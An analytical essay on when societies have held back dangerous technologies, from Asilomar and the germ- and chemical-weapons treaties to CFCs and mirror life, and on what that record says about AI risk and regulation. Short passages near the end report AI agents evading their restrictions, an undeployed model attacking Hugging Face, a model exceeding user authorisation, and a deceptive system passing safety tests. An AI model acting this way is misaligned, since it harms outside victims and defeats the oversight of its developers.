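Societies have held back dangerous technologies more often than pessimists tend to think, but restraint has seldom lasted when cheating was both easy to hide and worthwhile. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

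### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop. Mertz gave up the experiment, although Berg at first saw no real danger in it (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). By 1973 other researchers had spliced genes from different organisms and grown them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA.

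In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many scientists objected, but Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the pause was "universally observed".

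Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause, and nobody inspected the laboratories. But the field was small, and a scientist who broke the pause could gain little credit without publishing the result, which would reveal the breach.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most of them agreed to resume recombinant DNA experiments under strict rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. Riskier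 experiments also required bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law by withholding money from anyone who broke them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Commercial rivalry soon strained the arrangement. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The mistake was apparently honest, but the team kept working with the resulting clones after discovering it and destroyed them only later. An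 observer in a laboratory there found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech, founded in 1976 to sell products of the technique, legally avoided the rules by building genes artificially, which the guidelines did not cover.

The restrictions were short-lived mainly because the fears turned out to be exaggerated. The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the new rules shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. Berg wrote that by 2004 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

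Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause research over a risk they don't yet understand. It was an easy test, though, because the pause covered only some experiments and everybody expected it to end. If the danger had been real, scientists would have had to hold back for decades while companies waited to make insulin, and nobody knows whether they would have done so. Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes, where economic interests and moral disagreements were already entrenched.

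### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links his decision to pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no system for verifying that members comply. Imperiale and Casadevall attribute this partly to the difficulty of identifying a biological weapons programme. Making a nuclear bomb requires large plants to produce the nuclear material, whereas much of the equipment for growing germs is also used to make vaccines.

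The Soviet Union signed the treaty at once and then cheated on a vast scale. According to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, its leaders did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up biological weapons, and regarded the treaty as worthless. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that grew to 52 sites. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and military sites another 15,000. The Soviets bred germs that resisted several antibiotics, and before 1985 they had plague warheads available for intercontinental missiles.

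In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Infection Control Today puts the deaths at nearly 70 and attributes the leak to a faulty filter. Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts re-examined satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the facility, according to the National Security Archive. By 1984 the US government was openly accusing the Soviets of keeping an offensive programme, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts, but it could not prove the charge.

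Outsiders got proof only as the Soviet system fell apart. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989, and a British and American team visited some of the sites in January 1991. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The accident had killed dozens of people and given outsiders grounds for suspicion, but they took 15 years to settle the matter.

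Where inspectors can't establish the facts, a country that has ended its weapons programme has as much trouble proving it as others have detecting a programme that continues. Iraq filled missile warheads and bombs with biological agents in 1990, and in 1999 Davis reported that United Nations inspectors had no confidence that it had abandoned its programme. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stocks and concluded that the programme had ended in the mid-1990s. Iraq had given the inspectors reason for suspicion by deceiving and obstructing them.

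Imperiale and Casadevall judge the convention more favorably. It has 188 members, and they find no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. Weak demand probably explains some of that success. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own people, and a country with nuclear weapons already has a way to deter its enemies. But Davis writes that the American weapons worked and that the Soviets thought theirs were worth a great deal of money and secrecy, so weak demand is only part of the explanation.

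Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have argued about verification for decades, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections. More recently, the US State Department found Russia, China and North Korea in breach of the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Compliance and verification are on the agenda for the 2027 review conference. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August talks negotiators had five days left to agree on their recommendations.

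### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare their weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction and visit chemical factories that could produce more. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the United States became the last member with a declared stockpile to finish destroying it.

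Giving up chemical weapons stockpiles was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Gas rarely decides a battle between modern armies because well-equipped soldiers have masks and protective suits. Old munitions are also expensive to guard and liable to leak. Governments that kept using chemical weapons mostly used them on people without protection.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed that these were removed or destroyed. Yet investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin again in April 2017. The convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

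Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Just over five months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. The Arms Control Association reports that the State Department had also concluded that Russia kept an undeclared chemical programme.

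Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared, but they may easily miss a few grams in a laboratory, which is enough for an assassination. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, calls for inspections at suspect Russian sites and for members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refuses. The evidence against Russia has been public for years, so better detection alone would not solve this problem.

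### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. After several amendments, it ended almost all production. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

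Companies could switch to other chemicals at a tolerable cost. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the replacements. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money to convert their factories.

The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members may not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and they agreed to restrict imports of products that contain them. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by staying out, but loses $5 million in trade for each of its partners that joins. Once more than 20 partners have joined, the country is better off joining too, so early members make it easier to recruit later ones.

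Cheating can also be detected, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and instruments on other continents can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The cheating went on for several years before anyone exposed it, but this delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly. UN scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

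Some of the replacement gases turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. The Montreal Protocol is still the most successful of these cases, but conditions were unusually favourable, since CFCs were a small part of the economy and no army depended on them.

### Ninety-eight years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol did great harm for most of a century, even though nobody hid it. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a New Jersey refinery.

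The makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided that the makers took precautions, but it called for further study. The industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Alcohol could also prevent engine knocking, but General Motors held patents on the use of lead.

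Better evidence of lead's harm accumulated from the 1960s, but the American car industry turned against lead because it ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Most new American cars had a converter from the 1975 model year and needed unleaded petrol. Other countries followed at very different speeds, and Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021.

Anyone could see who was selling the product, so detection was never the difficulty. The profits went to a few companies, while the harm was spread thinly over everyone, took years to appear and was hard to trace to a cause in any one child. For decades those companies also controlled most of the evidence. Visibility helps people enforce a limit once they have agreed on one, but here that agreement took half a century.

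### One scientist breaks a norm

Edits to a human embryo's genes appear in every cell of the resulting child, who can pass them on. In 2015, after CRISPR had made such editing easy, scientists called on colleagues not to try it in pregnancies. *Trust in Science* compares this call with Asilomar, since in both cases informal discussions led to a published appeal and then to a larger conference.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was later born from an edited embryo. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not stopped him. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian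 biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to do similar work, but no other scientist reported such a birth in the five years after He's announcement.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies failed to prevent the first breach, but it survived. He Jiankui revealed his work because he wanted recognition, and others then saw him lose his job and go to prison. A scientist working for a secret client would have had no reason to announce the work. Most couples also have an alternative to editing, since clinics can screen embryos for many inherited diseases. Screening may do less to discourage editing if editing becomes safe and parents want traits that screening cannot provide. American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

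### Mirror life

The worry about mirror life, which does not exist yet, is that the first breach of a norm against creating it could be a catastrophe, even if the norm survived. Many of life's molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

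In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded it as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after analysing the danger. They thought it was at least a decade from being possible. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates 10 to 30 years.

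The science is uncertain because no mirror bacterium exists to study. Such a bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers thought its reversed structure might help it evade immunity but might also hamper some ways of infecting cells. Building one to find out, however, might be irreversible.

Scientists broadly agree that mirror life should not be created. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees", but finds that prevention is proving harder than it might seem. This is partly because the body breaks down individual mirror molecules slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, but research on them may also bring a living mirror cell closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established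 mechanism for deciding which of this work to restrict and which only to monitor.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND strategy, describes three kinds of people who might still try to create mirror life: those who reject the warnings, those who think they can control the risks, and those who want a weapon they believe they could control. The strategy recommends working with China from the start, because an agreement among American allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also warns that there may be few reliable signs before somebody succeeds. Scientists have acted unusually early, and the gain from creating a mirror organism looks small, since chemists can make many mirror molecules without one. Although scientists had a strong consensus by late 2026, they had no dependable way to enforce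 it.

### Will people build whatever they can?

These cases contradict the common belief that people will sooner or later build anything they can. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, has listed about 160 more candidate cases, though he says that many need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes weapons that spread radioactive dust, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

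He also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. Abandoned weapons projects get much less attention than weapons that were built, and later readers may assume the projects could never have worked. But restraint can also look more common than it was, because successful cheating leaves few traces too. If Biopreparat's staff had not defected, historians might count the Soviet Union among the countries that gave up germ weapons.

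In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) similarly argues that societies have held back technologies with obvious economic value. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). They also include strep A vaccines, which American regulators barred from human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, even though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that people can be slow to pursue a technology even when nobody is trying to slow it down. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

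A sceptic can reply that many of these technologies were less profitable or less decisive than they looked. Teller's giant bomb would have added little to arsenals that could already destroy any city. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost out because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel farther, and batteries remained poor for most of a century. Grace allows that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. Several technologies on her list were also delayed rather than abandoned. Nuclear power still produces about a tenth of the world's electricity, and fracking, which some countries banned, transformed the American energy industry.

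This objection rules out many of the cases, but not all. The American government gave up germ weapons that worked. Human cloning is perhaps the hardest case for the sceptic to explain. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued it or the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. But any such advantage would take decades to appear, and a government that expects to lose office in a few years has little reason to want it. The remaining cases show that people can leave a valuable technology alone, but they are much weaker evidence that people would do so when they expect it to give them a large advantage soon.

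### The pattern across the cases

| Case | Incentive to proceed | Who could defect | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Discoveries, later drugs | Any well-equipped laboratory | Publication, later funding rules | Full compliance for seven months |
| Biological weapons | Secret military advantage | States | No inspections | Huge Soviet programme, no known attack between states |
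| Chemical weapons | Terror, assassination | States | Inspection of declared sites | Declared stocks gone by 2023, some use continues |
| CFCs | Cheap chemicals | Companies, states | Trade data, air measurements | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Leaded petrol | Profit | Fuel companies | Open sale, but disputed harm | Sold for cars until 2021 |
| Embryo editing | Fame, later profit | Single laboratories | Mostly self-disclosure | One known breach, then punishment |
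| Mirror life | Science, possible weapons | Advanced laboratories | No dependable method yet | No organism so far |

Restraint has lasted where others could detect cheating, where a substitute met the same need, or where cheating brought little gain. The ozone treaty had all three advantages, and its trade penalties reduced the gain from cheating further. None of these conditions kept the Soviet Union from making germ weapons. Its leaders could hide the program, Biopreparat, and assumed that the Americans were keeping germ weapons too.

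Seven well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, and making a danger visible does little unless someone is willing to act on it. Leaded petrol was sold openly, and investigators publicly blamed Syria four years before it lost its vote. China cracked down on CFC-11 within about a year of the first published evidence, but compliance cost it little and its government had a reputation to protect.

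## How much does the historical record tell us about AI?

The historical record is weak evidence about AI in either direction. It shows that dangerous technology doesn't always end in disaster, but 81 years without a nuclear attack are still compatible with a worrying level of risk. People have also made most technologies safe by learning from accidents, which works only if people survive the accidents.

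### What 81 quiet years can show

If the chance of a nuclear attack is the same every year, r, then the chance of 81 years in a row without one is (1 − r)⁸¹. The record is evidence against any value of r that makes this chance very small. Statisticians often use 5% as the cutoff, and (1 − r)⁸¹ equals 5% when r is about 3.6%. The record is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any yearly risk up to about 3.6%.

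| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of an attack in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

The 3.6% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. It gives a chance of one in 83 for the next year and about 38% for the next 50. The starting assumption is crude. Someone impressed by deterrence would start with a lower risk and someone alarmed by the near misses with a higher one, and the quiet years alone can't show who is right.

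The record for AI is much shorter. The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release rule out only yearly risks above about 53%. Even that limit assumes the risk is constant, but AI systems in 2026 can do things that those in 2022 could not.

### Would anyone be left to count the disasters?

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, no historian would be alive to record it. Every historian therefore finds a past without one, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the deadliest risks. ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers and has nothing to do with the company.)

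Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and their people survive such an eruption 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and 50 have one that their people survive. Of these 550 surviving populations, 50, or 9%, find an eruption in their past. If they took 9% as the true chance, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if an event has probability P and people survive it with probability Q, it appears in a share PQ/(1 − P + PQ) of the surviving histories. As Q approaches zero, so does this share, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

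Thomas (2024) replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the argument overlooks one piece of evidence, humanity's survival so far. Populations on dangerous planets seldom last, so long survival suggests that a planet is fairly safe.

A second example shows how this corrects the error. Suppose there are 1,000 calm planets and 1,000 violent ones, and that in each of ten periods the chance of an eruption is 10% on a calm planet and 50% on a violent one. People again have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. At the end, about 389 calm planets still have people, but only two or three violent ones do. Among the planets whose people find exactly one eruption in their past, about 39 are calm and one is violent. People who see an eruption in one period out of ten should therefore conclude that the true chance is probably close to 10%, just as they would if eruptions never wiped anyone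 out. That conclusion is wrong on only about one of these 40 planets.

Thomas compares this with research on diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that all ten reached 100. If she had picked ten young people at random and all of them reached 100, their diet might be part of the reason. To decide how to treat humanity's survival, Thomas imagines an observer on Mars who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. That observer can count Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, and people on Earth know the same facts about eruptions.

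His argument depends on disputed views about how people should reason from their own existence, but it is more convincing than the one it answers. But it only lets us treat survival like any other evidence, which still leaves the wide range of risks in the table. The dispute also matters less for nuclear weapons than it seems to, because most nuclear attacks would leave plenty of people to record them. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural dangers, and noted that deep history generally provides little information about dangers people create.

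### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than wise policy.

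His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need materials that are hard to produce, but physicists learned this only by doing the research. If bombs were easy to make, a tiny fraction of people with a grudge or a delusion could destroy hundreds of cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15%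 of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and AI could plausibly produce any of them:

- Small groups become able to cause mass destruction. They might do so with the published weights of a model that can design a deadly pathogen.
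- Powerful actors gain from doing something that could devastate civilisation. The race dynamic is of this kind if each developer gains by taking risks with everyone's future.
- Many actors each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Companies that replace their managers one by one could have this effect.
- A technology carries a hidden danger, so that even people who were cooperating fully would go ahead with it by mistake. A superintelligence that passed every safety test and then turned on people would be an example.

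We can infer little about the next ball from past draws. If 20 earlier inventions were dangerous enough to count and none was black, the calculation used for nuclear attacks gives an upper limit of about 14% on the chance that the next one is. The calculation assumes that all the balls come from the same random mixture, which critics dispute.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that luck is hard to prove and that an urn is a very crude model of research. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map where each line of work leads and avoid the dangerous inventions. The warning against mirror life is a good example of this approach. The approach would be harder to apply to AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

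Bostrom's most controversial claim is that a general defence against inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction would require surveillance of everyone in real time, in some cases before the invention appears. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that such surveillance would not help even if the hypothesis is true. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule can itself make people want to cause mass destruction, so he wants any defence to avoid strengthening such rule. Both objections are to the proposed defence, and the hypothesis could be correct even if no acceptable defence exists.

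### How AI differs from the earlier cases

How reassuring the historical record is depends on which earlier technologies AI most resembles. The table below compares AI with two of the most dangerous.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Germ weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | None as a product | None, though related biology has much | Very large |
| Capable actors | Nine states | Many states, perhaps small groups | A few leading companies, others months behind |
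| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Little beyond laboratory equipment | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Germs reproduce | Copying a file is enough |
| Ease of checking | Fairly good, because plants are large | Very poor | Data centres are visible, their work is not |
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Years | Months |
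| Ability to act | None | Spreads and evolves without planning | Can plan and act |

The chip supply is the strongest reason for optimism. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than biological weapons, and governments could use the chip supply to check on developers.

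The comparison with uranium is much weaker once a model exists. A country needs more plutonium or uranium for every bomb it builds, but a developer can copy a model's weights for almost nothing and run one copy on far fewer chips than it needed to train the model. Better methods also let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer chips.

A few leading companies are also easier to watch than thousands of laboratories, but this advantage won't last long for any given ability if open models stay close behind.

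Commercial value makes restraint harder. CFCs were a small part of the economy and had substitutes, while AI companies have investors and customers who expect steady improvement.

AI's speed also makes it harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. Governments took decades to agree on nuclear limits, but the lead in AI changes every few weeks, so a rule written for one generation of models may be obsolete before it takes effect.

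AI's ability to act has no real precedent among these cases. Germs can escape from a laboratory, but they can't look for a way out, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for ways around their restrictions and found them. This ability also gives some reason for hope because AI, unlike a warhead, can refuse to take part in an attack, and some of those agents refused to join the one on Hugging Face.

Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on a scarce input, but it is as easy to copy as a pathogen and far more profitable than nuclear or biological weapons. These conditions are less favourable to restraint than those in the cases where restraint lasted.

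### The case that AI is normal

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. Whether AI is normal in this sense is the fundamental question in Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

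Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing products and from the slow process of people learning to use those products. They think benefits and risks arise mainly from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause sudden change outside it.

They give several reasons why use spreads slowly. One is that failures make people careful. A tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results relied on information that would come too late to be useful. Organisations also take time to change. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around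 it. Finally, AI cannot learn quickly where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious practice on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor see races in which competitors neglect safety as an old problem that regulators know how to solve. American meatpackers, steamboat owners and early airlines neglected safety while other people bore the consequences, and these races ended when regulation made the companies bear them. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped Waymo succeed, though four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are a very small sample.

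Narayanan and Kapoor prefer nuclear power as the comparison for competition between countries over AI. An unsafe reactor mainly harms the country that runs it, so countries never raced to build unsafe ones. But their analysis explicitly excludes military AI. This is a large omission because fear of a rival's weapons drove the nuclear arms race.

Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to cope with whatever happens. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender plans an advertisement or a fraud, so they would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff than on the model's refusal. The same defences would limit the damage from an AI system that acted against its developer's wishes. They oppose keeping AI in a few hands because this concentrates power. But they concede that policies such as encouraging open-source AI, which build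 resilience if AI is a normal technology, could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it is not.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

The past year's evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of reliability. They co-wrote a newer paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view, since the model was capable but went beyond what users had authorised. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a mathematician working with Claude, and Narayanan and Kapoor have always said that the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

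Adoption figures need similar care. The essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are now old, but they show that counting users can greatly exaggerate how much an economy has changed.

AI research is the main evidence against the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread slowly. The 2025 paper reported no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, yet Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and has helped to speed up the company's progress. Most of the usual obstacles to adoption are weak inside an AI company, because its staff know the tools, can test code quickly, and seldom need a regulator's approval to use a new model. Hospitals could therefore take decades to adopt AI while AI companies use it to build much more capable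 systems within a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that faster invention matters little until people deploy the results. The attack on Hugging Face directly challenges this, because it came from a model that OpenAI had not deployed. They also expected that a system that broke rules to reach its goal would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI did shut its agents down after the attack, but earlier warnings had not led it to do so, and by then outsiders had suffered harm.

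They also predict, as a way to test their essay, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion against people's own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not necessarily count against it, because people often give willingly.

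*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that interest in the original "AI as Normal Technology" essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, because a single product is weak evidence of AI's long-term course. The same caution applies to the more impressive models of 2026. A steady rise in the share of important decisions that organisations leave to AI would be better evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology than any one model.

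### Errors that people could survive

The strongest reason to distrust the record is that most of its successes came from correcting errors that society had survived. Steamboat boilers killed American passengers for decades before the law required effective inspections. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators added rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Each failure left people who could find the cause and change the rules. These cases show that societies can learn from disasters, but they are very little help in predicting how societies would handle a technology whose first serious failure was permanent.

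Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips quickly and steals them from the shop, its owner will never put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer for systems that fail openly, but a deceptive system could pass every minor test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies. These methods will be enough only if detection improves faster than deception, and we can't learn from earlier technologies whether it will.

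They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But AI differs from the asteroid in that developers keep changing AI systems while researchers study them.

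Physicists faced a similar question about a first failure when they asked whether a particle collider could start a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider could produce had been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues thought the anthropic shadow made this argument worthless, but if Thomas is right, the survival of the Earth and Moon is good evidence that colliders are safe. AI developers have no comparable record because no natural process has been producing superintelligences on Earth for billions of years.

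## Could laws or agreements between states stop the race?

Laws could slow the race inside one country, and a treaty between the United States and China could in principle slow most of the rest. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no limit on the pace of AI development, and the two governments had agreed only to discuss the risks and tell each other about incidents.

### Amodei's five principles

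A law can bind a company's competitors, which the company cannot do itself. Amodei relies on this argument. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed voluntary commitments but warned that one company backing out is enough to endanger the public.

Amodei's proposals became stricter during the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared the most powerful models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of any such model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that would make the other three worse.

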